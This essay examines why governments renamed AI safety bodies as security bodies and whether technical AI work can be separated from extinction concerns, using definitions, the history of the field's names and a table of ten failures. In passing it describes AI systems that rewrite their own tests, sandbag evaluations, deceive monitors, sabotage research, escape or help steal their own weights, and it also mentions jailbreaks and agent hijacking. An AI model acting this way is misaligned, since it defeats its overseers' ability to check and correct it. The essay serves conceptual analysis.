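# Renaming AI safety as AI security or AI control, and whether the technical field can be separated from existential risk

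## What is being renamed, and three things separation can mean

Between February 2025 and May 2026, the British, American and international bodies that governments had founded to work on "AI safety" all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government, became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, the date of the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which linked such institutes in nine countries and the European Union, had set out in its November 2024 *Mission Statement* to start "a new phase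 of international cooperation on AI safety". About a year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, removed "Safety" from the title of its consortium of outside organisations, as NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain. CAISI has since changed its name again, and by October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

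The word "safety" is still used elsewhere, as in the title of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026 that includes a section on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

The official renamings leave it unclear what else has changed. In an older argument among researchers, some want a technical field of reliability and control that does not rest on the fear of human extinction. Both disputes depend on a few terms that people use loosely, and sometimes in two senses at once.

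### The terms

AI safety is research and policy that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Almost everyone would count a test of whether a self-driving car stops at red lights as AI safety, but people agree less about what else the term covers. Some experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* limit it to whether a model works reliably, while others also include deepfakes and biased decisions.

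In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They then distinguish the concept people would give if asked (the "manifest" concept) from the one that governs how they use the word (the "operative" concept). They argue that many researchers would probably accept the broad definition, yet often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal and keep the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. That gap explains a good deal of the confusion over the renamings. When a government is reported to have dropped safety, someone with the broad concept in mind thinks of the red lights, while someone with the narrow one thinks of extinction.

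Definitions also differ on whether they cover harm caused by users as well as by designers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2016 paper that set the field's early technical agenda and described its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. Taken literally, that definition excludes harm done by a terrorist whose model works as designed.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the usual AI example. As systems become more capable, they become more agentic, meaning that they can take long sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Some of those goals conflict with human interests. Since more resources help with nearly any goal, the systems gather resources, and in the worst case they take what people need to live and people cannot take it back.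 "Catastrophic" is a looser term that covers any harm on a very large scale. An engineered pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential if humanity recovered.

AI alignment is the technical work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In one standard method, people pick the better of two answers from a model, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding model that is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests. That might only waste someone's afternoon. An argument that misalignment could lead to extinction needs further premises about how capable the system is and whether anyone can still correct it.

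Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent that copied itself onto servers its operators could not reach would be an example. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad end, such as someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The two need different remedies. A model that faithfully pursues whatever its user wants is well aligned with that user, and for the same reason easy to misuse. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, made the same distinction in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days after he renamed the institute. Kyle (2025) wrote that risks may come from malicious people who misuse models and also "from the models themselves".

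The term "AI security" has two meanings, and the newer one comes largely from governments. Among specialists, it means protection against people who attack or misuse AI systems. In model poisoning, a typical attack, someone adds corrupted examples to a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves when it encounters a chosen phrase. Axios found that experts fully agreed that security covers outside threats of this sort. Since 2025, governments have also used the term for the study of AI risks to national security, such as testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The concern in that test is what the model can do for its user, rather than an attack on the model.

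AI control is work on limiting the harm an AI system could do even if its aims are bad. Suppose a company uses a powerful model to write software but does not trust it. The company can have a weaker model that it does trust read all the code and pass anything suspicious to a human reviewer. Alignment researchers try to give the powerful model good aims, whereas control researchers assume that the attempt may have failed. In older usage, "the control problem" meant the much broader problem of keeping powerful AI under human direction, so when "AI control" is used as the name of a whole field, readers have to work out which sense the writer intends.

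Safety engineering is the established practice of finding and reducing hazards in aircraft, reactors and other critical systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of cars. American regulators crash them into walls with dummies inside, publish the measurements and set standards from the results. Some researchers regard AI safety as a branch of this practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this view is mistaken because it fits poorly with the broad definition.

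AI ethics is research on bias, privacy, accountability and other social harms of AI. A typical study checks whether a hiring program gives lower scores to women than to equally qualified men. The community that does this work is largely separate from the AI safety community and has its own conferences and literature, but under the Safety Conception all of this work is also AI safety.

The widely read International AI Safety Report 2026, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises it, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control, so a field that covers reliability but not existential risk would have to split that category.

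### Separation by name, by scope and by reason

People who propose separating the technical field from existential risk, or who accuse a government of having done so, may mean any of three changes.

Separation by name gives work a new label without changing the work. A clear recent example is President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law already covers under "artificial intelligence", namely machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A spam filter that met the legal definition of AI before the order became Super Intelligence after it, though it worked the same way.

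Separation by scope means dropping some of the problems. When the British institute opened in 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. According to the 2025 press release, it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle promised in the same release that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true if the institute had never done much on bias, and only a comparison of its projects before and after can settle that. Kyle wrote in his letter that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, so the government can keep working on a subject that an institute drops.

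Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that boundaries of this kind influence not only which tasks belong to a discipline, but also what its members read, whom they work with, and which of them count as experts when politicians want advice.

Separation by reason keeps the same work but changes the justification for it. One of the NIST consortium's task groups works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models. A researcher who feared human extinction from AI could want all of these studies, but NIST's stated goal is "confident, effective use of large language models for intelligence analysis".

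An imaginary team shows how the three meanings differ. The team tests whether a language model hides its own errors. The researchers give the model a programming task that it cannot finish because they have removed a file it needs, then check whether it admits the failure in its final report. They repeat the task after telling the model that nobody will read the code. They also have the model summarise medical records, and compare how openly it admits mistakes to patients who write fluent English and to patients who do not. Finally, they tell the model that its developers will retrain any version that fails, and check whether it hides more. The team calls its work "AI safety" and argues in its grant application that a powerful system able to hide its faults could escape correction, which could lead to human extinction.

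| Kind of separation | Sign on the door | Task list | Grant application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By name | Now reads "AI security" | All four tests continue | Still gives extinction as the reason |
| By scope | Still reads "AI safety" | The comparison between patients goes, as a matter for AI ethics | Still gives extinction as the reason |
| By reason | Still reads "AI safety" | All four tests continue | Argues that hospitals and intelligence analysts cannot use a model that hides mistakes |

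A narrower scope could equally have led the team to drop its retraining test. That omission would have mattered for a different reason, since the retraining test bears most directly on loss of control and the comparison between patients bears on fairness. A report that the scope narrowed is therefore incomplete unless it includes what was dropped.

Outsiders can see a new name, but they can't tell from it what tests the team runs. To detect a change of scope, they need to compare task lists or publications from before and after it. A change of reason might show up only in applications and budget requests, with the team publishing the same papers it would have published anyway.

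In practice these changes often happen together, and one can cause another. Suppose the team wins funding with the argument about hospitals. Two years later, the funder asks why it is paying for the retraining test when no hospital has ever reported a model that hid errors to avoid retraining. The team now has to defend the test on grounds its application left out. The word "demonstrable" in the American renaming may be another example. In its statement, the Commerce Department directs CAISI toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" gives a reason for choosing risks. Read strictly, it also shortens the list, because a danger that would come only from future systems is hard to demonstrate now.

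The parties to the debate want different changes. Ministers in London and Washington have wanted a new name and a justification based on national security and economic growth, and those in London have also wanted an institute that does not work on bias. Many engineers would be content with separation by reason, which would let them justify tests of AI systems the way other engineers justify tests of brakes. Some alignment researchers want a name of their own, either to keep the extinction problem from getting lost among other harms or to do the technical work without having to defend the extinction argument. Critics of that argument want to change both the reasons and the scope, and to put more effort into harms that AI already does, but they do not necessarily support the security label. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) responded to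 the British renaming by warning about the risks of using advanced AI models for military purposes.

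## Earlier names for the field and what happened to them

The governments that dropped "safety" in 2025 and 2026 gave up a word that researchers worried about extinction had adopted only about ten years earlier. Those researchers had other names for their field before that, and they have tried more since. The history of "AI safety" fits a cycle well, in which the researchers pick a mild word, newcomers take it at face value, its meaning widens, and the researchers look for another. "Alignment" fits this cycle only in part, and the other names hardly fit it at all.

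### "Friendly AI" and the "control problem"

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first planned to build advanced AI itself. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, recounts that he defined a "Friendly AI" as one that is generally benevolent and whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. The name described what he hoped to build and didn't hide the stakes, since he expected the first self-improving AI to have nearly absolute physical power over the world. The institute later turned to studying the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A small group used the phrase "Friendly AI" and then mostly dropped it. The history doesn't mention large numbers of outsiders adopting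 the phrase and broadening its meaning.

Paul Christiano, another early researcher, wrote about designing safe AI systems on a blog called *AI control*. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, a reference page he updated until 2017, complained that the name "the control problem" can sound adversarial, as though someone had already pointed a rocket in a bad direction and now had to wrestle with it. "Alignment" was supposed to suggest pointing the rocket in a good direction. He also objected to "AI safety" because he wanted a name that made good outcomes part of the job of building the machine. Engineers, he argued, have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because a bridge that falls down is just a badly built bridge.

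Christiano titled a November 2016 post *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, so the three terms were openly competing by then. "Control" fell out of favour but later returned in its current, narrower sense, which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses. This is an exception to the cycle, in which a name's meaning widens with use.

### What "accidents" made respectable

The term "AI safety" owes much of its standing to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which is the source of the narrow definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote. The paper was written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals.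 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so invited speculation.

They illustrated five research problems with an office cleaning robot:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
- It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray phone without asking somebody every time (scalable oversight).
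- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
- It takes habits it learned in an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

Some of the older worries remain in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", a problem that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied in very advanced AI. The fear of machines that gather too much power resembles the paper's concern about a robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The paper suggests that designers might penalise a robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence is "empowerment", the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about the future state of its environment. The paper explains that this measure is inadequate because a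 robot's choice of whether to press a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit. A graduate student can work on finding a better measure without having any opinion about extinction.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also distanced itself somewhat from the people who had worried about AI first. Its related work section lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and says they had not focused much on modern machine learning. The conclusion spends a couple of sentences on larger accidents, describing them as a risk that is harder to gauge but worth preparing for.

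In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous. He said it would still read perfectly well as a paper about tipping over vases, and he meant this as praise, up to a point. In his account, the paper and a research agenda from the computer scientist Stuart Russell made it normal to talk about safety in a field that had rarely discussed anything going wrong. But people who cared about extinction then began to "use AI safety as a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk". Critch wasn't sure this had been a mistake at the time. By 2020 he thought it was a real problem, because he kept hearing people say that navigation for self-driving cars was not really AI safety.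 He asked what would count as AI safety if keeping AI-driven cars from crashing did not.

David Krueger, a founding research director at the British institute, gives much the same account in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He thinks the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern legitimate by broadening it, and he calls the effort partially successful. His example is the institute's other research director, Yarin Gal, who described himself as an AI safety researcher but not as an AI *existential* safety researcher. Other people also took the 2016 paper's definitions literally. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of that paper's problems to systems in real use and examines what the accident categories miss in those cases.

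Critch and Krueger wrote a long report together, so their accounts are not independent. If they are right, though, the name broadened because the people who chose it wanted it to cover more, not because newcomers misunderstood it. The confusion that bothered Critch in 2020 would then be largely a result of that choice.

### The proposal to say "accidents" everywhere

Around 2017 the safety community discussed a proposal to take the paper's vocabulary further and replace "AI risk" with "AI accidents" wherever the phrase fitted. Proponents argued that "AI risk" makes people picture a hostile superintelligence, so a sceptic who worries about biased court software feels obliged to disagree with it. "AI accidents" covers harms of every size, including a racist algorithm, the 2010 "flash crash" in automated trading, a household robot that cooks the cat after someone tells it to make dinner, and,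 at the extreme, an AI that converts the planet into paperclips because its designer asked for paperclips. A sceptic could doubt the more extreme examples and still agree that accidents are worth preventing.

The proposal had two other advantages. "Accident" implies that nobody meant any harm, which avoids comparisons with science fiction. And a junior government official might not want to be the one who brings up extinction, but a discussion of accidents would include the very large ones unless somebody excluded them.

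There were good objections to the word "accident". It suggests a malfunction, whereas the core worry about advanced AI is that a system might do enormous damage by working exactly as specified. It also doesn't indicate how large the damage could be. One critic expected a bait and switch, in which researchers would sign up to prevent accidents like car crashes and then learn that they had endorsed a theory about superintelligence. Another worried that researchers would relabel their existing work to get funding, as chemists had done when nanotechnology was in fashion. Robots often bump into things, so most of robotics could pass as accident prevention. The proposer replied that if the two kinds of work shared a label, funding was more likely to spill over to the unpopular one.

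Nobody in that exchange had data, though one participant suggested trying the new wording in the next survey of AI researchers. The critics look better in hindsight, because they foresaw that "accidents" would cause the same kind of confusion that Critch later described for "safety".

### One research agenda, two explanations

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) chose mild words on purpose in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and one of them explained the strategy publicly. The paper sets out four problems in machine learning (ML): making models withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them, aligning them, and reducing the dangers of the setting in which people use them. Its examples of disaster include the flash crash, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and a stop sign printed on a shirt. It defines its field as research to make the adoption of machine learning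 more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The most direct references to anything like extinction are in an appendix, which rates each problem partly by whether progress on it would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes".

In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks explained that the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) so as not to alienate readers, and "kept x-risks implicit, only hinted at them", to prevent needless dismissiveness. He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He didn't expect philosophical arguments about alignment to achieve this, and preferred to offer interesting problems and reward good work with prestige. He then explained how each problem in the paper related to existential risk. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author did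 this at greater length in a forum series, noting that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

| Problem | Reason in the 2021 paper | Reason in the newsletter and forum series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting attacks | Attackers can disguise malware so that a detector misses it | One AI could exploit flaws in another AI that judges whether its actions serve human values |
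| Spotting anomalies | Operators need early warning, as in a nuclear plant | The same tools could reveal engineered pathogens and rogue AI systems |
| Honest output | People need to know when to trust a model and when to override it | A model could hide its plans until people can no longer stop it |
| Clarifying values | Moral views change, for instance on how to distribute vaccines | A bad choice of values could become permanent |

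This looks mostly like what the previous section called separation by reason, since the two versions give different justifications for working on nearly the same problems. The academic paper does discuss models that deceive their monitors, comparing them to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and it links resistance to attacks with AI systems that game their objectives. But it mentions power-seeking in only one sentence, while the forum series has a whole section on training AI systems to avoid gaining more power than they need, on the grounds that misaligned systems could permanently disempower humanity. A researcher who read only the paper therefore got fewer reasons for the work and very little about power-seeking, one of the most alarming problems on the list.

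Hendrycks published the explanation himself, so it would be unfair to call this concealment. The two-track approach also didn't last long. Nine months after the paper, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) openly argued the case about existential risk to researchers, in the ordinary terms of industrial risk analysis.

The paper gave "safety" a wider scope than the 2016 paper had, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes. This counts against the cycle in one respect, because the people who widened the term included a researcher motivated by existential risk.

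### How "alignment" and "safety" traded places

"Alignment" had at least two early meanings. Yudkowsky used it for the entire problem of developing advanced AI whose operation leads to good outcomes, including debates about how quickly such a system might become more capable. Christiano used it much more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. Neither chose the word to reassure people. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it referred to the hard technical part of preventing extinction, at a time when most AI researchers weren't thinking about that problem and many doubted it was real or found it silly to talk about an AI system's intentions. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis described "AI alignment" as more popular than "AI safety" and more specific to existential risk.

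Alignment then became commercially useful. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, only continued whatever text it received. To get a translation of "apple" into French, a user had to type a short list of fruits with their French names and leave the last one blank. GPT-3 could already translate, but it didn't reliably follow an instruction to do so. Alignment methods made such models usable by ordinary customers. Krueger says that problems he and others had worked on for years went from being seen as nonsense to being central to AI almost overnight, and that "alignment" came to mean getting language models to do what we want. He regards this as a different problem from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a model can also fail out of ignorance. *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) was harsher, arguing that the field was solving the old problem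 of building a product people will pay for.

A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. This is only one conversation, and the terms probably swapped reputations less neatly than it suggests. In July 2023, *What is 'AI alignment'?* (Snoswell, 2023) still gave them their older reputations. It described "AI safety" as including concrete issues such as bias, misuse and labour exploitation, and "alignment" as a speculative Silicon Valley approach that overlooked them. Three months later, a critic in The Gradient made nearly the opposite objection to "alignment", that it had become product development.

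Of the episodes in this history, "alignment" came closest to separating the technical work from existential risk on a large scale by giving people another reason to do it, and apparently nobody planned this. Researchers adopted the techniques, and paying customers supplied a justification unrelated to extinction. Krueger thinks the term's resulting vagueness is dangerous because each confusion makes the technology look better than it is. A company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model seems aligned to its staff, which doesn't show that anyone can check. It may mean that the model follows instructions, which is much less than having values one could trust with real power. People also infer from "alignment is solved" that "AI will go well", although someone planning a coup could use a perfectly obedient system.

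*Don't call it AI alignment*, a forum post written after ChatGPT's release, objected to the word "alignment" on different grounds. It argued that people disagree about ethics, so it is unclear what an AI should be aligned with. Based partly on an informal Twitter poll, it claimed that even many utilitarians would not want an AI devoted entirely to utilitarianism. It also argued that a general-purpose model has no single designer's intention to match. The post's main concern was that people keep control of their future, so it recommended "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for its technical problem, two names that Yudkowsky had found inadequate. Readers replied that "safety" was also a problematic name, asking whether anyone would call an AI safe if it were certain never to conquer humanity but killed thousands of people a year.

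### Saying it outright

Critch and Krueger had already tried a blunter name, "existential safety". Their 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, discusses human extinction throughout its roughly one hundred pages. Critch knew that the report would "not go down easy" with readers unwilling to think about the subject. He tried not to lose readers over probabilities, welcoming those who put the risk at 1% as much as those who put it at 30%.

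The new name also covered a different set of problems. Critch thought extinction was more likely to come from many AI systems interacting than from one disobedient system. Every AI could obey its owner and humanity could still die out, much as every driver can get where they want to go while everyone breathes the exhaust. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough. The interview led one listener to admit, in the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, to having assumed without ever examining it that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe.

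"AI existential safety" has kept its meaning better than the other names, probably because few people use it unless they share the concern about existential risk. But the name is long, and people tend to shorten it in conversation. Krueger now finds that people are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, while the term still covers a larger set of concerns. The longer name was meant to remove roughly this ambiguity.

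### Did any of the names bring people in?

The evidence on recruitment is thin and comes mostly from people who took part in it. In 2020 Critch guessed that at least 30% of researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would agree in some form that AI might cause human extinction, up from roughly none six years earlier. He called this a very rough impression and knew that people were being polite to him. His 30% included people who thought extinction was inevitable and saw no point in resisting it, and only a single-digit percentage wanted to do something about the risk.

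Even if his guess was accurate, the name "AI safety" can't account for all of the change. Computer scientists were becoming more willing to discuss harms of every kind. In 2018 a group within their main professional association proposed that peer reviewers should require papers to consider negative impacts, and by 2020 NeurIPS was asking authors for statements about them. AI was also improving quickly, and some of the people Critch spoke to gave that as their reason for keeping an open mind. Hendrycks set a target of a third of the field for *Unsolved Problems*, but that target isn't evidence that the paper's milder wording changed anyone's mind.

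"Safety" and "alignment" spread furthest of the field's names, and their early users complain most about what became of the names. This somewhat supports the idea that a name cannot both recruit widely and keep a narrow meaning. But the two spread for different reasons. "Safety", with its examples of vases and cleaning robots, made it easier for researchers to work on reward hacking without embarrassment. "Alignment" spread because GPT-3 gave companies a reason to pay for the work, and they would have had that reason whatever the field was called.

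## What "security" and "control" take in and leave out

The British government replaced "safety" with "security", and some researchers now use "control" for work on AI systems they don't trust. Engineers used both words long before anyone applied them to AI. "Security" suggests an attacker. Much current AI research on "control" assumes that the model may be working against its owner, although the word itself sounds neutral.

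### The intent test

The usual distinction between safety and security is whether someone meant to cause the harm. When a hospital's AI misreads an X-ray and gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, the hospital has a safety problem if a flaw in the image caused the error, and a security problem if someone caused it by tampering with the AI's training data.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, build their definitions on this test. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, institutions or its surroundings, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. During an attack, a secure system keeps confidential information private, resists unauthorised changes and stays available to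 its users. A security problem therefore requires something worth protecting, an adversary and a weakness that the adversary can exploit, whereas a safety problem can arise without an adversary.

Their clearest illustration comes from telecommunications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number from what he received, and if the two differ, he knows that noise has damaged the message. The checksum is useless against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message, compute a new checksum and send Bob both. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Noise can do as much damage as Eve, but only Eve reacts to the defence. This is the best reason for distinguishing the two words, since testing a system against noise shows very little about how well it would withstand an attacker.

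The test works less well for misuse, because it doesn't settle whose intention counts. Lin and colleagues use "misuse" for both safety problems, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice to a trusting user, and security problems, such as an attacker tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code. But suppose a user simply asks for instructions to make a weapon, and the chatbot answers because nobody trained it to refuse. Under the definitions, this could be a security problem because the user means harm, or a safety problem because nobody attacked the system and its developer never wanted it to give that answer.

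### A second test, and where the two goals collide

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security partly by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. This usually classifies cases the same way as the intent test, since outsiders who damage a system mostly do so deliberately.

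Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, show why the direction of harm matters. Critics of jailbreak research say that jailbroken models give naive, impractical advice on building bombs, so the attacks pose no practical danger. That may be right about safety, but even if the advice is useless, a jailbreak is still a security failure because an attacker broke a guardrail the developer built. Qi and colleagues think such failures deserve study in their own right, since more capable models will need the same kind of guardrails to hold.

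Safety and security researchers also measure success differently. Suppose ordinary use triggers a fault in a system once in a million times. A safety engineer might accept that rate, but an attacker who finds the fault can trigger it every time. Safety work usually tries to reduce the expected loss, averaged over the situations a system is likely to meet. Security work tries to reduce the maximum loss over all the situations an attacker could create, so a single successful attack can discredit a defence that works very well on average.

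The same change can improve one measure and worsen the other. Qi and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. The model becomes harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital that hardened its X-ray model this way could end up with more wrong diagnoses when nobody was attacking it. Watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated, raise a different problem. They inform honest users, but a determined forger may be able to remove them, and politicians who require watermarks for transparency may wrongly expect them to stop forgers too.

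Qi and colleagues conclude that anyone managing AI risk should explicitly name both safety and security as goals. Their best evidence comes from medical devices. American manufacturers already had to follow risk-management rules for safety, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues also found that one of Meta's reports on its Llama language models uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of the AI itself, though a word count is weak evidence of what engineers did.

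The choice of word could also affect who pays for the harm a model causes. Under American law, with many caveats, a company that released a model without guardrails might be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user had bypassed its guardrails, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

The distinction between safety and security is hard to translate into some languages. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and Russian has *bezopasnost*. A translator could use the same Chinese word in both names of the British institute. Qi and colleagues describe how this mattered in nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators had to spell out which they meant because the United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology. Information about how it guarded its own facilities could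 expose their weak points. Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble over AI if one government's idea of "AI safety" includes defence against attackers and another's doesn't.

### Ten failures

The table below compares safety, security and control in particular cases. The safety and security columns follow the intent test. The control column uses the newer, narrow sense of limiting the harm from a system whose aims may be bad.

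| Failure | Safety | Security | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A driverless car misreads a road closure | Yes | No | No |
| A hiring model gives women lower scores | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot encourages a vulnerable user's delusions | Yes | No | No |
| Several firms' trading agents, each working as instructed, set off a market crash | Yes, though no single system failed | No | No |
| A user obtains weapon instructions from a chatbot | Yes, if it answers a plain request | Yes, if the user tricks it | No |
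| A thief copies a model | No | Yes | No |
| A hidden instruction on a web page hijacks an agent | No | Yes | Partly |
| Someone retrains a downloadable model to strip out its safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| A coding agent cheats on its tests | Yes | No | Partly |
| A model secretly sabotages the research its owner gives it | Yes | Only if the model counts as the adversary | Yes |

Several of these classifications depend on facts that nobody knows at the time of the failure. If a vandal had moved the cones at the road closure, the car's mistake would be a security failure, even though the car's records might look the same. If the model had copied itself to an outside server instead of being stolen, that would be a control problem, although much the same safeguards might have prevented either.

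An organisation that took "security" literally would drop the first four rows. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made this objection to the British renaming. It compared an exclusive focus on misuse to ignoring whether an airplane is safe and worrying only about who is flying it. It gave the examples of AI systems that malfunction while running water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets, where the damage could be enormous and no one would have intended any of it. (What the British institute does under its new name is a separate matter, since governments use "security" more broadly than the intent test allows.)

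"Control" takes in even less, fully covering only the last row. It partly covers the hijacked agent, because limiting what an agent can access reduces the damage it can do, no matter who is giving it orders. It also partly covers the agent that cheats on its tests, since someone monitoring its work may notice, though that agent may not be trying to deceive anyone. It doesn't cover the retrained model, which runs on a stranger's computer where its developer can't monitor or restrict it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers prevention so difficult for such models that it recommends also preparing society for their misuse.

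### When the system is the adversary

The model that sabotages research is hard to classify. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, which fits their definition because no person intended the harm. But the argument from Alice and Bob supports treating the model as a security problem. A checksum works against noise because noise doesn't adapt to it, but Eve can. A model that can recognise a safety test and behave well until the test is over is much more like Eve than like noise, so tests designed to find accidents would give false reassurance, as a checksum would against Eve.

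*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, avoids the problem by sorting risks according to who the adversary is. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. In a mistake there is no adversary, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper also sets aside structural risks, in which many people, organisations and AI systems produce a harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented. The market crash in the table is an example.

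Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because a bad person and a bad AI system call for different defences. For misalignment, they first try to give the model good aims. In case that fails, they also treat it as an "untrusted insider", an idea borrowed from computer security. Lin and colleagues also list malicious insiders among the adversaries security has to deal with, though their other examples are hackers, criminals and states. If a model can be an insider, the sabotage case is a security problem after all.

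Shah and colleagues warn that their categories of risk overlap. A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This would be a safety failure because no developer intended it, a security failure because a criminal took part, and a control failure because the system was escaping its owner.

The hard case used to be mostly hypothetical, but the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". One example it gives is sandbagging, in which a model that can tell it is being tested understates its dangerous abilities. Qi and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that safety researchers were paying more attention to adversaries, particularly in work on existential risk.

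None of the three words separates existential risks from other risks. Lin and colleagues list existential threats under safety, but their intent test would put some of them under security. If a group of people used an obedient AI system to design a pandemic that killed everyone, the harm would be intentional, and so a matter for security. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that future general AI poses catastrophic risks both from misaligned systems and from people who misuse aligned ones. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, so reducing safety risks can increase security risks.

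All three words also cover small harms. A stolen spam filter is a security failure, a car that brakes for a plastic bag is a safety failure, and a model that quietly does poor work to avoid a dull task is at least partly a control problem. A government's switch from "safety" to "security" therefore doesn't in itself drop existential risk. For the same reason, researchers who want a field that doesn't depend on the fear of extinction can't get one just by choosing among these names.

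### The case for calling it "security"

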